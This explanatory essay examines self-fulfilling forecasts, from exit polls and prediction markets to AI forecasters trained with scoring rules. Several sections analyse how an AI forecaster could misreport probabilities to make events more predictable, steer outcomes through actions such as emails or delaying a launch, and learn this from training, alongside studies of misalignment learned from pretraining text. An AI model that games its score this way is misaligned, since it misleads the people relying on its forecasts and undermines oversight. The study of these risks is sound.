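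Knowing the result in advance can keep many people from voting. Until 2005, people in some of France's overseas territories voted after the media had published exit polls from the mainland. In *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (2015), Rebecca Morton and colleagues used the end of this arrangement to estimate that the exit polls had cut turnout by about 11 percentage points. They also found that people who did vote were more likely to choose the expected winner.

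Forecasts that leave some doubt seem to matter less. In *One in a Million* (2020), Alan Gerber and colleagues showed US voters different polls before elections for governor, some suggesting a close race and others a comfortable lead. The polls changed how close voters thought the race was, but not their decisions about whether to vote. The effect may be larger when a forecast is given as a probability, because people often mistake a 70 percent chance of winning for a landslide. In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes found in experiments that probability forecasts made people more certain of the result and less willing to vote in a game where voting cost them money.

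A campaign that inflates its own odds could therefore lose votes if its supporters think the election is already won, or gain them if undecided voters join the likely winner. The economist Eric Zitzewitz told Breen that the danger is probably greatest early in a primary, when voters and donors are still looking for the strongest candidate in their part of the party. At that stage a small market can make an unknown candidate look serious, and Rasooly and Rozzi's results suggest that moving its price would be cheap.

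The CFTC raised this concern in 2024, when it tried to stop Kalshi from listing contracts on control of Congress. It argued that the prices could affect fundraising, morale and turnout. A federal appeals court refused to block the contracts because the agency had too little concrete evidence, though it left room for a different ruling if campaigns were found urging supporters to buy them. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* still describes the effect of market prices on elections as unresolved. Its simulations can't answer the question because the simulated voters never see the price.

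### Do short forecasts speed up AI?

Some people worry that predicting powerful AI within a few years helps bring it about. Investors who believe the prediction provide money sooner, and a lab that expects its rivals to succeed soon may cut testing to keep up. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned that even talk of a race could encourage developers to neglect safety.

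*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, supports part of this argument with a mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, teams take greater risks when they know more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is barely ahead or barely behind has the most to gain from skipping precautions. An accurate betting market on Lab Y's next release would give Lab X this kind of information. But the model leaves out much of what labs care about, including lawsuits and customers who want reliable products.

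A forecast that powerful AI will arrive soon could also slow its development. Governments that expect powerful systems in three years have more reason to regulate them now than governments that expect them in thirty. The net effect is hard to measure because real progress both shortens forecast timelines and attracts investment, so the two can happen in the same year without one causing the other.

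Random changes to forecasts would avoid this problem, and Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment happens to include a small test. By day 60, 46 of their markets had settled. After adjustment for starting prices, events had happened about 9 percentage points more often in markets whose prices were raised than in those whose prices were lowered. With so few markets, the margin of error was about 36 points either way, so the result is consistent with no effect. Most of the 817 markets were also about subjects other than AI, and an AI lab seems very unlikely to change its plans because of a five-point move on Manifold. Forecasts of short timelines could plausibly speed up AI, but nobody has measured the effect.

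### Training AI on predictions that it will misbehave

Predictions about AI can also reach AI systems directly, because language models learn from internet text, some of which describes AI deceiving people or seizing power. A model might learn from this that an AI is supposed to behave badly. Researchers call this possible result self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means behavior that goes against the developers' intentions.

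This effect can occur without any incentive, because the model is imitating a pattern in its training text. Nobody has to hold a bet, and the model gets no reward when the prediction comes true. Banning insiders from trading or changing how forecasters are scored would therefore do nothing to prevent it.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a small language model from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They trained one version on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, which made up about 1 percent of the total text. AI systems misbehaved in one set of these documents and behaved well in the other.

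The researchers then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in 4,174 situations. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own. The invented documents covered situations like 2,671 of these, but not the rest.

| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, situations the documents covered | Bad choices, other situations |
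|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The extra stories of bad behavior had a small effect, and none on situations they didn't cover. Removing text about AI made a larger difference, which suggests that ordinary web text encourages bad choices. But the filter removed neutral discussion of AI along with the gloomy predictions, so the experiment can't show how much the predictions contributed. Stories of good behavior had the clearest effect, helping a great deal even in unfamiliar situations.

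Developers usually train a model further to make it a useful assistant before releasing it. After this training, the model trained on extra stories of bad behavior made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behavior easier to train away. But when they added the stories only towards the end of the initial training, some of the harm lasted. The benefit of stories of good behavior also lasted. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on those stories made bad choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text.

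These models were far smaller than the leading ones, and they only picked answers to two-option questions. The researchers also had the resources for only one training run per version, so a six-point difference deserves less confidence than a 36-point one.

Some large developers take the idea seriously. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* discusses the same hypothesis. Anthropic has blamed misbehavior by its Claude models mainly on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted in *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*. In a technical post, Anthropic says stories about admirable AI systems were among the training materials that worked surprisingly well against such behavior. Their success is weak evidence about the cause, because good examples might help even if Claude had learned to misbehave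 from something else.

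## Does scoring a forecaster for accuracy reward it for steering events?

A forecaster scored for accuracy gains when its predictions come true, unlike a language model that learns bad behavior from gloomy text. If people react to its forecasts, the forecaster has a reason to choose them partly for the reactions. Proper scoring rules don't prevent this. In a 1956 paper on such rules, the computer scientist John McCarthy explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the event, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij note in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). Juan Perdomo and colleagues coined the term "performative prediction" in 2020 for cases where that assumption fails.

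### How readers react

Let p be the probability a forecaster publishes, and let f(p) be the true chance of the event once people have read the forecast and reacted. If nobody reacts, f(p) does not depend on p. A fixed point is a value of p for which f(p) = p.

Social scientists once argued about whether accurate public forecasts were possible. The economist Oskar Morgenstern raised doubts in 1928. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that at least one accurate forecast exists if the true chance of an event changes smoothly with the published forecast, according to Heitzig's *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (2026). For a yes-or-no event, the true chance can't be below a forecast of 0 percent or above a forecast of 100 percent, so the two must be equal at some forecast from 0 to 100 percent.

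Abrupt reactions to forecasts can make an accurate forecast impossible. Boeken and colleagues imagine a government that orders social distancing if the forecast chance of a Covid wave is above 50 percent, and does nothing otherwise. The wave always comes unless the government orders distancing, so any forecast above 50 percent prevents the wave and any other forecast guarantees it.

Other events have several accurate forecasts. In the newspaper example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the true chance of a bank run after the AI system publishes p is

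f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The table applies the quadratic score to five possible forecasts.

| Published chance of a run | True chance after readers react | Forecaster's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

If the AI system publishes only accurate forecasts, it scores equally well at 10 and 90 percent, so the score gives it no reason to prefer 10 percent, the forecast that would probably save the bank. It would avoid 60 percent, because an accurate forecast that lies between two others never earns the best score under a strictly proper rule. If it can publish any forecast, it does best by announcing that a run is certain. That forecast is slightly wrong, but it makes a run so likely that it scores higher than any accurate forecast.

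Heitzig thinks the forecaster's freedom to choose between accurate forecasts is a bigger problem than its influence, since people consult forecasters in order to be influenced. In his example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer. Forecasts of 10, 80 and 90 percent would each be accurate if she and her investors were given it. By picking one, the forecaster makes a decision about her company that she never asked it to make.

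### Why exaggeration pays

A forecaster can gain by misreporting even when there is only one accurate forecast. Suppose the event is a June release by Lab X, and

f(p) = 0.6 + a(p − 0.6).

Here a measures the forecaster's influence. If a is 0.2, raising the forecast by 10 percentage points raises the true chance by 2 points. If a is below 1, the only fixed point is 60 percent.

Writing q for the true chance f(p), the average quadratic score is

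q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p − q)².

The first two terms measure how predictable the event is, and the last is the penalty for misstating its probability. A forecaster with influence over the event can accept a small penalty in exchange for making the event more predictable.

| Influence (a) | Best report | True chance | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 0.2 | 63% | 61% | 0.521 |
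| 0.4 | 80% | 68% | 0.536 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 0.600 |

An honest forecast of 60 percent would score 0.520 in every row. In the last row, the forecaster announces that the release is certain, and one time in five it doesn't happen.

A small exaggeration can improve a forecaster's score because the penalty for inaccuracy is tiny. With an influence of 0.2, raising the forecast from 60 to 61 percent raises the true chance to 60.2 percent. This makes the event more predictable, which adds 0.0008 to the average score, while the inaccuracy subtracts only 0.0001. The penalty grows with the square of the error, so a large enough exaggeration lowers the score. At 70 percent, the gain in predictability is 0.009 and the penalty is 0.013, so the forecaster scores worse than at 60 percent.

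The same reasoning applies to almost any fixed point. An accurate forecast can be the best one only by coincidence, such as when f is flat at exactly that point, or when the true chance is exactly where a small change doesn't affect predictability (50 percent for the quadratic score). Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the probability of such a coincidence is zero for a response function picked at random from a broad class of smooth functions. Their proof covers every strictly proper scoring rule that is smooth enough, but not forecasts of exactly 0 or 100 percent, which leave no room for exaggeration.

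### How wrong would the forecast be?

For the quadratic score, the best report satisfies

p − f(p) = a(p − 0.5),

unless it has already reached 0 or 100 percent. The error is therefore the forecaster's influence multiplied by the distance of its report from 50 percent, and it can't exceed a/2. A forecaster with an influence of 0.4 could misstate the chance by at most 20 points. In the Lab X example, it does so by 12.

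Simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues show that errors can reach this limit when influence is 0.5 or less. Above 0.5, the largest errors shrink because the true chance follows the forecast more closely. If a is 0.9 in the Lab X example, the forecaster announces 100 percent and the true chance becomes 96 percent. The error is only 4 points, even though the forecast has raised the chance of a release by 36 points. A very influential forecaster can therefore look more honest than a less influential one, and an accurate record doesn't show that a forecaster hasn't influenced events.

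The size of the error also depends on the scoring rule. In general, the error is at most the forecaster's influence, multiplied by how steeply the score rises as the event's probability becomes more extreme and divided by how fast the penalty for misreporting grows. Under the logarithmic rule, which developers also use to train language models to predict text, this limit is about 22 percentage points times the influence, compared with 50 under the quadratic rule. With an influence of 0.4, the Lab X forecaster would report about 73 percent under the logarithmic rule, and the true chance would be about 65 percent.

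Questions with more than two possible answers are harder to analyze, so Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random response functions for events with five outcomes. They dropped 52 that took too long to compute. In the other 948, the best-scoring report was an average distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities, which is like overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7. The middle half of the errors fell between 0.042 and 0.138. Errors tended to be larger when the forecaster had more influence and when the accurate forecast was more lopsided.

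These simulations suggest that substantial errors don't require a strange or carefully chosen response function. But the functions were random and linear and weren't fitted to real readers' behavior, so 0.10 is not an estimate of how wrong a real forecaster would be.

### When readers do the opposite

Forecasts can also make an event less certain. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) compares two kinds of reaction to a forecast. In drift, the true chance moves towards the forecast, as in the Lab X example. In reversion, a confident forecast moves the chance back towards 50 percent, as when a candidate's supporters stay home because they think she has already won.

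Suppose a candidate would have an 80 percent chance of winning if nobody published a forecast. Under Chan's reversion formula, publishing 80 percent would cut her true chance to 69 percent. Only a forecast of 73 percent would match the true chance that results from publishing it. But a forecaster with a quadratic score does best by publishing about 68 percent, which raises her true chance to 76 percent by keeping enough of her supporters worried. This time the forecaster understates her chances, but its aim is still to make the result more predictable.

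Chan proves that for any strictly proper scoring rule, reporting the original chance is never the best choice in either model unless that chance is 0, 50 or 100 percent. He also adds a penalty for misreporting that is caught by an auditor, who is more likely to catch larger lies. Higher penalties bring the best report closer to the original chance, but no finite penalty makes the two equal, because a tiny lie carries almost no risk of being caught.

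Chan uses "honest report" to mean the chance of the event before anyone publishes a forecast, while Oesterheld and colleagues use it to mean a fixed point, a forecast that is accurate once published. The two are the same under drift but not under reversion, where the candidate's original chance is 80 percent and the fixed point is 73 percent. The fixed point is more useful to someone who wants to know whether she will win, since a published forecast of 80 percent would be 11 points too high. Chan acknowledges that a forecaster can't avoid influencing the event when every possible forecast changes its chance.

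### Steering people towards an easier question

So far, exaggerating has carried some penalty for the forecaster. It can avoid the penalty entirely if people use its forecasts to choose between options, because they will see the result of only the option they choose and can't score the forecasts about the others.

Suppose Lab X's executives will launch a product in either June or July, and will choose the month with the better chance of reaching a million users. The true chances are 50 percent for June and 25 percent for July. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the executives choose June, and the forecaster's average quadratic score is 0.50. If it instead claims that June has only a 20 percent chance, they choose July, and its average score rises to 0.625. The forecaster scores better with July because an outcome with a 25 percent chance is easier to predict than one with a 50 percent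 chance. The lie about June doesn't lower its score, since nobody finds out whether a June launch would have reached a million users.

The numbers come from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm's 2010 work on decision-making, which Boeken and colleagues adapt. They also describe a forecaster who finds traffic on Route A hard to predict. It announces a terrible jam there, all the drivers take Route B, and it earns a high score for accurately forecasting Route B. They prove that no ordinary scoring rule guarantees an accurate forecast for every way forecasts might influence people's choices, even when each option's chance of success is fixed.

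This may be worse for the executives than the exaggerated launch forecast. The only forecast they can check is perfectly accurate, but it led them to choose the option with half the chance of success.

### When the forecaster can act

Forecasters can sometimes influence an event directly, as an AI agent at Lab X could by sending emails or changing code. Such a forecaster can improve its score while reporting honestly. If it raises the chance of a June release from 60 to 95 percent and reports 95, its average score rises from 0.52 to 0.905. It would earn the same score by lowering the chance to 5 percent and reporting 5.

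The gain of 0.385 is about 24 times what the forecaster could get through its published number alone with an influence of 0.4. Which outcome it pushes for depends on how hard each is to bring about. A launch is usually easier to delay than to guarantee, so a forecaster that cares only about its score would probably choose delay.

Boeken and colleagues divide the expected penalty under the Brier score, an equivalent of the quadratic score in which lower is better, into

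(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

A forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better, has two parts. The first is the forecaster's error, measured as the squared gap between its forecast and the event's true probability. The second is the uncertainty of the event itself, which is 0.24 when the probability is 60 percent and 0.0475 when it is 95 percent. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, it rewards the forecaster for eliminating its error. Once it has done that, it can improve its expected score only by making the event more predictable.

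A forecaster can improve its score innocently by learning more. If it discovers that Lab X has finished its safety tests, it may raise its forecast of a launch from 60 to 95 percent without affecting the launch. A forecaster that gave the same forecast and then made the launch happen would get the same score. Checking whether events forecast at 95 percent occur 95 percent of the time wouldn't distinguish the two forecasters either, because both would pass.

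Choosing another proper scoring rule doesn't remove the incentive. Under any strictly proper rule, an honest forecaster's expected score is a strictly convex function of the event's true probability, so if the event is uncertain, moving its probability in at least one direction raises the expected score. Hudson (2024) warns in *Joint Scoring Rules* that forecasters could therefore push inflation, crime or healthcare towards more predictable outcomes, whether or not those outcomes are good. He notes that "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one," and in the most extreme case he mentions, a forecaster kills people for this reason.

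Whether steering is worthwhile still depends on the stakes. If a forecaster earns $1,000 for each point of its score, raising the probability of the launch from 60 to 95 percent is worth $385 on average, and few people would risk their jobs for that. But a forecaster may answer many related questions, and if a delay at Lab X would make a hundred of them more predictable by the same amount, the same act would be worth $38,500.

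### When the incentive is weak or absent

Most forecasts probably have very little influence on the events they predict. Whether a launch happens in June, for example, rarely depends on one published forecast. If a is 0.02, a forecaster judged by the quadratic score would misstate the chance by at most one percentage point.

An arbitrary prediction can become more accurate because people respond to it. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants faced the same choice five times and learned after each round what an AI had predicted. The game was based on Newcomb's problem, in which a player takes either one box or two, and the predictor's guess normally determines how much money is in one of them. When the AI always predicted that people would take both boxes, more of them began to do so and its accuracy rose, but its accuracy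 stayed about the same when it always predicted that they would take one. In the usual version of the game, though, a player who expects the uncertain box to be empty has a good reason to take both, so the result is weak evidence of how people would react to a forecast that doesn't affect their payoffs.

A forecaster also has to know how readers will react. Oesterheld and colleagues make the demanding assumption that it does. If the Lab X forecaster mistakes reversion for drift, it will exaggerate when it should understate, and its score will fall.

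Learning by trial and error would be slow. With an influence of 0.4, reporting 80 percent instead of 60 improves the average score by only 0.016, while individual scores vary far more from one event to the next. A forecaster would have to try each report on about 5,500 similar events before the average difference was twice its typical random error. A human forecaster will never see that many similar launches. An AI system might make that many forecasts in training, but it could learn that the higher report scores better only if its forecasts affected the outcomes. The gain from direct action is much larger, so it would be far easier to notice.

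Each forecaster also has less influence when many contribute to the published number. In a model from Oesterheld and colleagues, the public sees a weighted average of everyone's forecasts, and each forecaster is scored on their own. Someone with 1 percent of the weight has 1 percent of the influence, so a possible error of 20 points shrinks to 0.2. If everyone's weight is that small, the average ends up close to a fixed point, though if there are several, it could be any of them. If one forecaster has half the weight, the average can still be far off. The model assumes that each forecaster acts alone, but a thousand copies of one AI system that coordinated their answers would act like a single forecaster with their combined weight.

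Averaging the forecasts of a crowd does not prevent a forecaster from changing the outcome directly. An engineer who supplies one forecast out of a thousand has almost no influence on the average, but she can still delay the launch and improve her own score.

These results all concern forecasters that maximize their score, taking their own influence into account. Many people just say what they believe, and an AI system might do the same, because rewarding a model for accuracy doesn't guarantee that it will look for every way to improve its score. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that training on a fixed set of past data gives a model no reward for steering, since its predictions can't change what has already happened. Treutlein and Hudson reach a similar conclusion in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* about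 training that gives a forecaster no credit for its influence.

That argument is convincing about what the training rewards, but steering could still arise in other ways. Hudson points out that a model might learn to compare several possible forecasts and choose the one with the highest expected score. It might also learn from historical data to aim for accuracy in general, then use its influence once it detects that people are reading its forecasts.

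Developers could also select for steering by accident. Suppose a company tests many versions of a forecasting model on the public and keeps the one with the best record. If two versions are equally knowledgeable but one makes events slightly more predictable, the company will tend to keep that one, even if its developers trained it entirely on past events. Bengio and colleagues therefore want developers to choose between versions using only the fixed data.

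## Do AI systems trained to forecast learn to steer what they forecast?

Developers now train language models to forecast real events, rewarding them for forecasts that match the outcomes. Whether this could teach a model to steer events depends mainly on whether the model can affect them during training. Most published training runs used questions that were already settled, so the model could not affect the events. But newer systems learn from questions that are still open, and AI agents already trade on the outcomes of such questions with their own money.

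### How the training works

Outcome-based reinforcement learning starts with a question, such as one asked on 1 June about whether Lab X will release its model by 30 June. The forecasting model receives news from before 1 June, reasons in writing and gives a probability. A program then looks up what happened, scores the probability and adjusts the forecasting model so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The developer repeats this over thousands of questions.

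The usual reward is based on the Brier score, a penalty of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. In many versions, the model answers the same question several times, and training reinforces the answers that earn more reward than the group's average.

| Forecast | Penalty if released | Against the average | Penalty if not | Against the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
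| 50% | 0.25 | 0.12 worse | 0.25 | 0.23 better |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.03 worse | 0.36 | 0.12 better |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.04 better | 0.49 | 0.01 worse |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.12 better | 0.81 | 0.33 worse |

A release makes the model more likely to forecast 90 percent next time, and a delay makes it much less likely to. In this group, the 90 percent forecast becomes more likely on average only if the true chance of a release is above 74 percent.

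In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a fairly small model on 10,000 settled Polymarket questions and roughly 100,000 more program-generated ones. For each Polymarket question, they picked a random date while betting was open and gave the model only headlines from before that date. The model saw each question once, in date order, because with repeated exposure it learned the answers instead of how to forecast.

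On 1,265 later questions, a combination of seven forecasts from the trained small model had an average penalty of 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1 and 0.215 for the same small model before training. Polymarket's prices did better than any of them, at 0.151.

One standard training method, GRPO, also divides each group's results by their spread. This shrinks the large penalty for a confident miss more than the small reward for a confident hit. In the table's example, the 90 percent forecast would then gain whenever the true chance was above 54 percent. When Turtel and colleagues used this method without safeguards, 39 percent of the model's forecasts fell within ten points of 0 or 100 percent. Without the division, 8 percent did. Exaggerated forecasts alone are therefore not evidence of steering, because the training arithmetic can produce them even when the forecasts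 influence nothing.

*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a larger model to do its own research by searching a news archive, reading articles and running calculations. The model forecast 1,028 events whose outcomes were already known. It forecast each event as of about four dates, seeing only the news published by each date, and received a separate reward for each forecast. On new events, its average penalty fell from 0.731 to 0.626. These penalties are on a different scale because some of the events had more than two possible outcomes. Spreading the probability evenly would score 0.771 on this scale.

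Most of that improvement came from better judgment about the evidence. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06. The articles the trained model chose improved forecasts by only 0.011 to 0.016, whichever model read them.

### How good are AI forecasters?

The trained model did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6, but both did worse than the human crowd. The crowd typically assigned the actual outcome about 1.5 times the probability the trained model did. The test replayed news from March to May 2026 and did not include stronger models released since.

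In a live test, models forecast events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't leak. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the summer of 2024, the best language model on one such test, ForecastBench, had a penalty of 0.122. The combined forecasts of ordinary people did about as well, at 0.121, and expert forecasters did better, at 0.096. In the live trading experiment described earlier, all six models lost money on Kalshi in early 2026.

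Newer models have done better at a related task. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) describes a platform where agents make predictions from disguised financial data. At the platform's live events, agents running Claude Opus 5.5 returned 20.2 percent, those running Kimi K3 returned 11.1 percent, and those running GPT-5.6 Sol returned 2.2 percent. People wrote their own instructions for these agents, so the differences don't come only from the models. The disguise also makes steering difficult, because an agent can hardly influence a company if it doesn't know which one it is.

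### When could training reward steering?

| Training questions | Can the model affect the outcome? | What the update could reward |
|---|---|---|
| Already settled | No | Better forecasts, or finding leaked answers |
| Live, with private forecasts | Only through side effects, such as web searches | Better forecasts, and steering only if a side effect matters |
| Live, with published forecasts | Yes, if people react | Forecasts that make the event more predictable |
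| Live, with tools or money | Yes | Actions that help decide the event |

As Bengio and colleagues argue, training on questions that are already settled can't reward steering. It can still reward a model for cheating in another way, by finding an article that gives away the result. Turtel and colleagues used another AI model to find and remove test questions with such leaks.

Live questions with private forecasts are almost as safe. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that collects about 2,000 questions a day from 72 websites and keeps 500. At eight each evening, a model forecasts events due the next day, such as whether Dallas will reach a high of 84 to 85°F. The system stores the forecasts, looks up the results 24.5 hours later and updates the model. Three open-source models improved over successive rounds.

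A forecast stored in a file can't change the weather in Dallas. But the model must search the web at least once before it answers, and thousands of searches could slightly affect the outcome of a question about which topics are trending. If the developer bets on a forecast, it also stops being private, because the bets could move a price that other people react to. Using next-day questions further limits the risk by leaving little time to influence the outcome.

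Once people read the forecasts and react, the update can reward exaggeration, depending on how the developer compares the answers. Suppose the forecaster from the previous section, with an influence of 0.4, gives a 60 percent chance of release in three of its four answers and 80 percent in the fourth. The developer publishes the 80, which raises the true chance to 68 percent. The event is now more predictable, but that helps all four answers equally. The published forecast is off by 12 points and the others by only 8, so the update discourages the exaggeration.

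If the influence were above 0.5, the published forecast would end up closer to the truth than the other three, and the update would reinforce it. The update could also reinforce smaller exaggerations if the developer compared each answer with a typical past score instead of with the rest of the group. Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the group's average score doesn't change the average update, but their proof assumes that forecasts don't affect the outcome.

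Comparing answers within a group gives less protection against steering when the agent can act. Suppose that in one of the four attempts, the agent sends an email that raises the chance of release from 60 to 95 percent, then forecasts 95. The other three attempts are scored on the same outcome, but their forecasts stay at 60 because the agent doesn't know about the email in those attempts. The expected penalty is about 0.12 lower for the attempt with the email than for the others, so the update reinforces both the email and the confident forecast.

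An agent would also learn this much faster in training. At 500 questions a day, the earlier forecaster would need three weeks to complete its 5,500 trials each of honesty and exaggeration, even if every event responded to forecasts in the same way. For the email, about six trials with it and six without would be enough. But reinforcement can only strengthen behavior the agent has already tried, so an agent that never sends such an email will never be rewarded for it.

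### Learners that changed their own data

The most direct experiments on this used very simple learning programs. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had a program predict two random numbers at every step. Both numbers averaged zero, so zero was the best prediction for each. But if the program predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became easier to predict at the next step. The program could therefore make its later task easier by accepting an error now.

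With ordinary training, the programs almost never learned to make their own task easier. They often did once the researchers added population-based training, which runs many copies side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. The effect was strongest with many copies and frequent replacements. The score hadn't changed, but ordinary updates corrected only the current error, while the replacement step also favored copies that had made their later data easier.

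Population-based training was one cause, and a second test showed another. In this test, the programs were meant to maximize only their immediate reward, but one action lowered that reward and raised the next one. Programs trained with a standard method called Q-learning still chose that action 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. Because the programs tended to repeat their actions, Q-learning credited the current action with a benefit that the previous one had produced.

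Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service whose recommendations changed what its users liked. With population-based training, the recommender became more accurate but also changed users' interests more. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60 percent of the time, which suggests that testing a weak recommender can miss behavior that would appear in a stronger one.

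In Hudson's toy experiments, predictors learned to manipulate a decision-maker when their training rewarded it. Removing the reward undid the behavior more slowly and less completely than the remedy he was testing did. A developer who discovers the problem late therefore might not be able to fully remove it by retraining on settled questions.

These experiments show that steering can emerge from a training process without anyone intending it. They are weak evidence about how often it would emerge in a language model, because the researchers built in an easy way to influence the data. A language model forecasting real events would have rarer and harder-to-find opportunities, although it would have far more information about how people react to forecasts than the systems in these experiments had.

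### The Predict-O-Matic

A predictor might start steering even if its training never rewarded steering. Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) imagines a machine that learns from data and answers questions about the future. An engineer in the story points out that the machine's answer is part of the future it is predicting. If the machine judges each possible answer by assuming it has already given that answer, any answer that would make itself come true looks certain to be right. The machine might then settle on self-fulfilling prophecies.

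John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, doubted that a system trained to forecast would learn to steer what it forecasts, and offered $100 for a clear account of how things could go wrong. He argued that a learning program treats data about itself like any other data. Its model of the world might include a box called the Predict-O-Matic that makes accurate forecasts, without giving that box any special treatment. The program also couldn't base a forecast on that same forecast, because it would still be computing it.

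Lukas Finnveden replied in the comments that this was reasonable for a machine trained on a fixed set of past data. He added that if the machine forecast live events and learned from the outcomes, training would favor versions that found self-fulfilling answers. John_Maxwell agreed that this sounded more like reinforcement learning and said it wasn't the design he had in mind, so they disagreed mostly about how the machine would be trained.

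Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, showed that a machine could come to make self-fulfilling prophecies even if it doesn't model the effects of its forecasts. In her example, the machine announces either A or B, and the probability that it announces A equals its estimated probability that A will happen. If it announces A, A happens 99 percent of the time. If it announces B, B always happens. If the machine starts by announcing A half the time, A happens 49.5 percent of the time, so the machine lowers its estimate and announces A less often. After re-estimating from fresh data a hundred times, it announces A only about 18 percent of the time, and eventually it always announces B.

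The machine in this example isn't steering in the usual sense, because it doesn't choose B to improve its score. But if B were a bank run, depositors would be harmed all the same. In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell suggested that a predictor with only a rough picture of itself might still make self-fulfilling prophecies if it believed that extremely accurate predictors existed.

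Evan Hubinger, who had also argued with Maxwell in the comments, later developed the concern with four co-authors in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023). They accept that training on historical data gives a model no reason to account for its own influence. But it also gives the model no reason to ignore that influence, because both approaches would score the same on that data. The model's behavior once people start reading its forecasts therefore depends on how it generalizes. Its training text includes many people reasoning about how others will react to a prediction, so it could learn to reason that way too.

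One example is a model trained on old share prices and news, whose owners trade on its forecasts. If it predicts a fall, the owners sell and the price drops. Shareholders would struggle to prevent this by ignoring forecasts they don't like, because each is better off selling, like depositors in a bank run. Rejecting forecasts that look bad would also favor futures that only look good, and people are poor judges of complicated events far in the future.

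A common reply is that training immediately penalizes a model that gives a worse answer now to make later questions easier. This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary training would produce long-term schemes, and it fits what happened to the simplest programs in the 2020 experiments. It applies less well to a single forecast that makes itself come true, because that forecast has no immediate error to penalize.

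Hubinger and colleagues don't claim that models generally try to maximize their accuracy, and they think training a model purely to predict may be one of the safer ways to get useful work from a powerful AI. They show that training a model on questions whose outcomes are already settled doesn't guarantee it will behave safely later, but their argument gives little idea of how likely a model is to steer outcomes.

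### AI agents that trade

An agent trained to make money from contracts has a trader's incentive to make its own side win. Its training can reward this only if the market is real. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed trading on four Kalshi events from January 2026, covering Bitcoin, New York's temperature and American football. Each trader started each event with $1,000.

| Trader | Total result | Return |
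|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model | −$110.62 | −2.8% |
| Random trades | −$5.13 | −0.1% |
| A rule that trades against unusual price moves | +$66.68 | +1.7% |

The random trader lost less than the language model mainly because it traded less. Results from four events and one small, old model are weak evidence of what current agents could earn. Because the recorded results can't change, training an agent on these replays couldn't reward it for manipulating outcomes. The training could still give the agent a preference for outcomes that favor its trades, with unknown consequences in a live market.

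In a live market, an agent faces a similar tradeoff to the manager at Lab X, but it has no career to lose, so the expected penalty depends on what its training or its operators impose. One developer may also run many copies of the agent. If 1,000 copies each hold 20 Yes shares, raising the chance of a release from 40 to 90 percent adds $10 to each copy's expected profit and $10,000 to the developer's. If the developer trains the copies on their total profit, even a copy with a tiny position has a reason to try to bring about the release.

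Copies may also make the same mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a language model trade with one another on quiz questions. If the correlation between two agents' errors is ρ, then N agents are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. The correlation was 0.70, so ten agents were worth only about 1.4. Their market picked the right answer 67.6 percent of the time, no better than the 70.2 percent that one agent managed alone, and using 40 agents didn't help.

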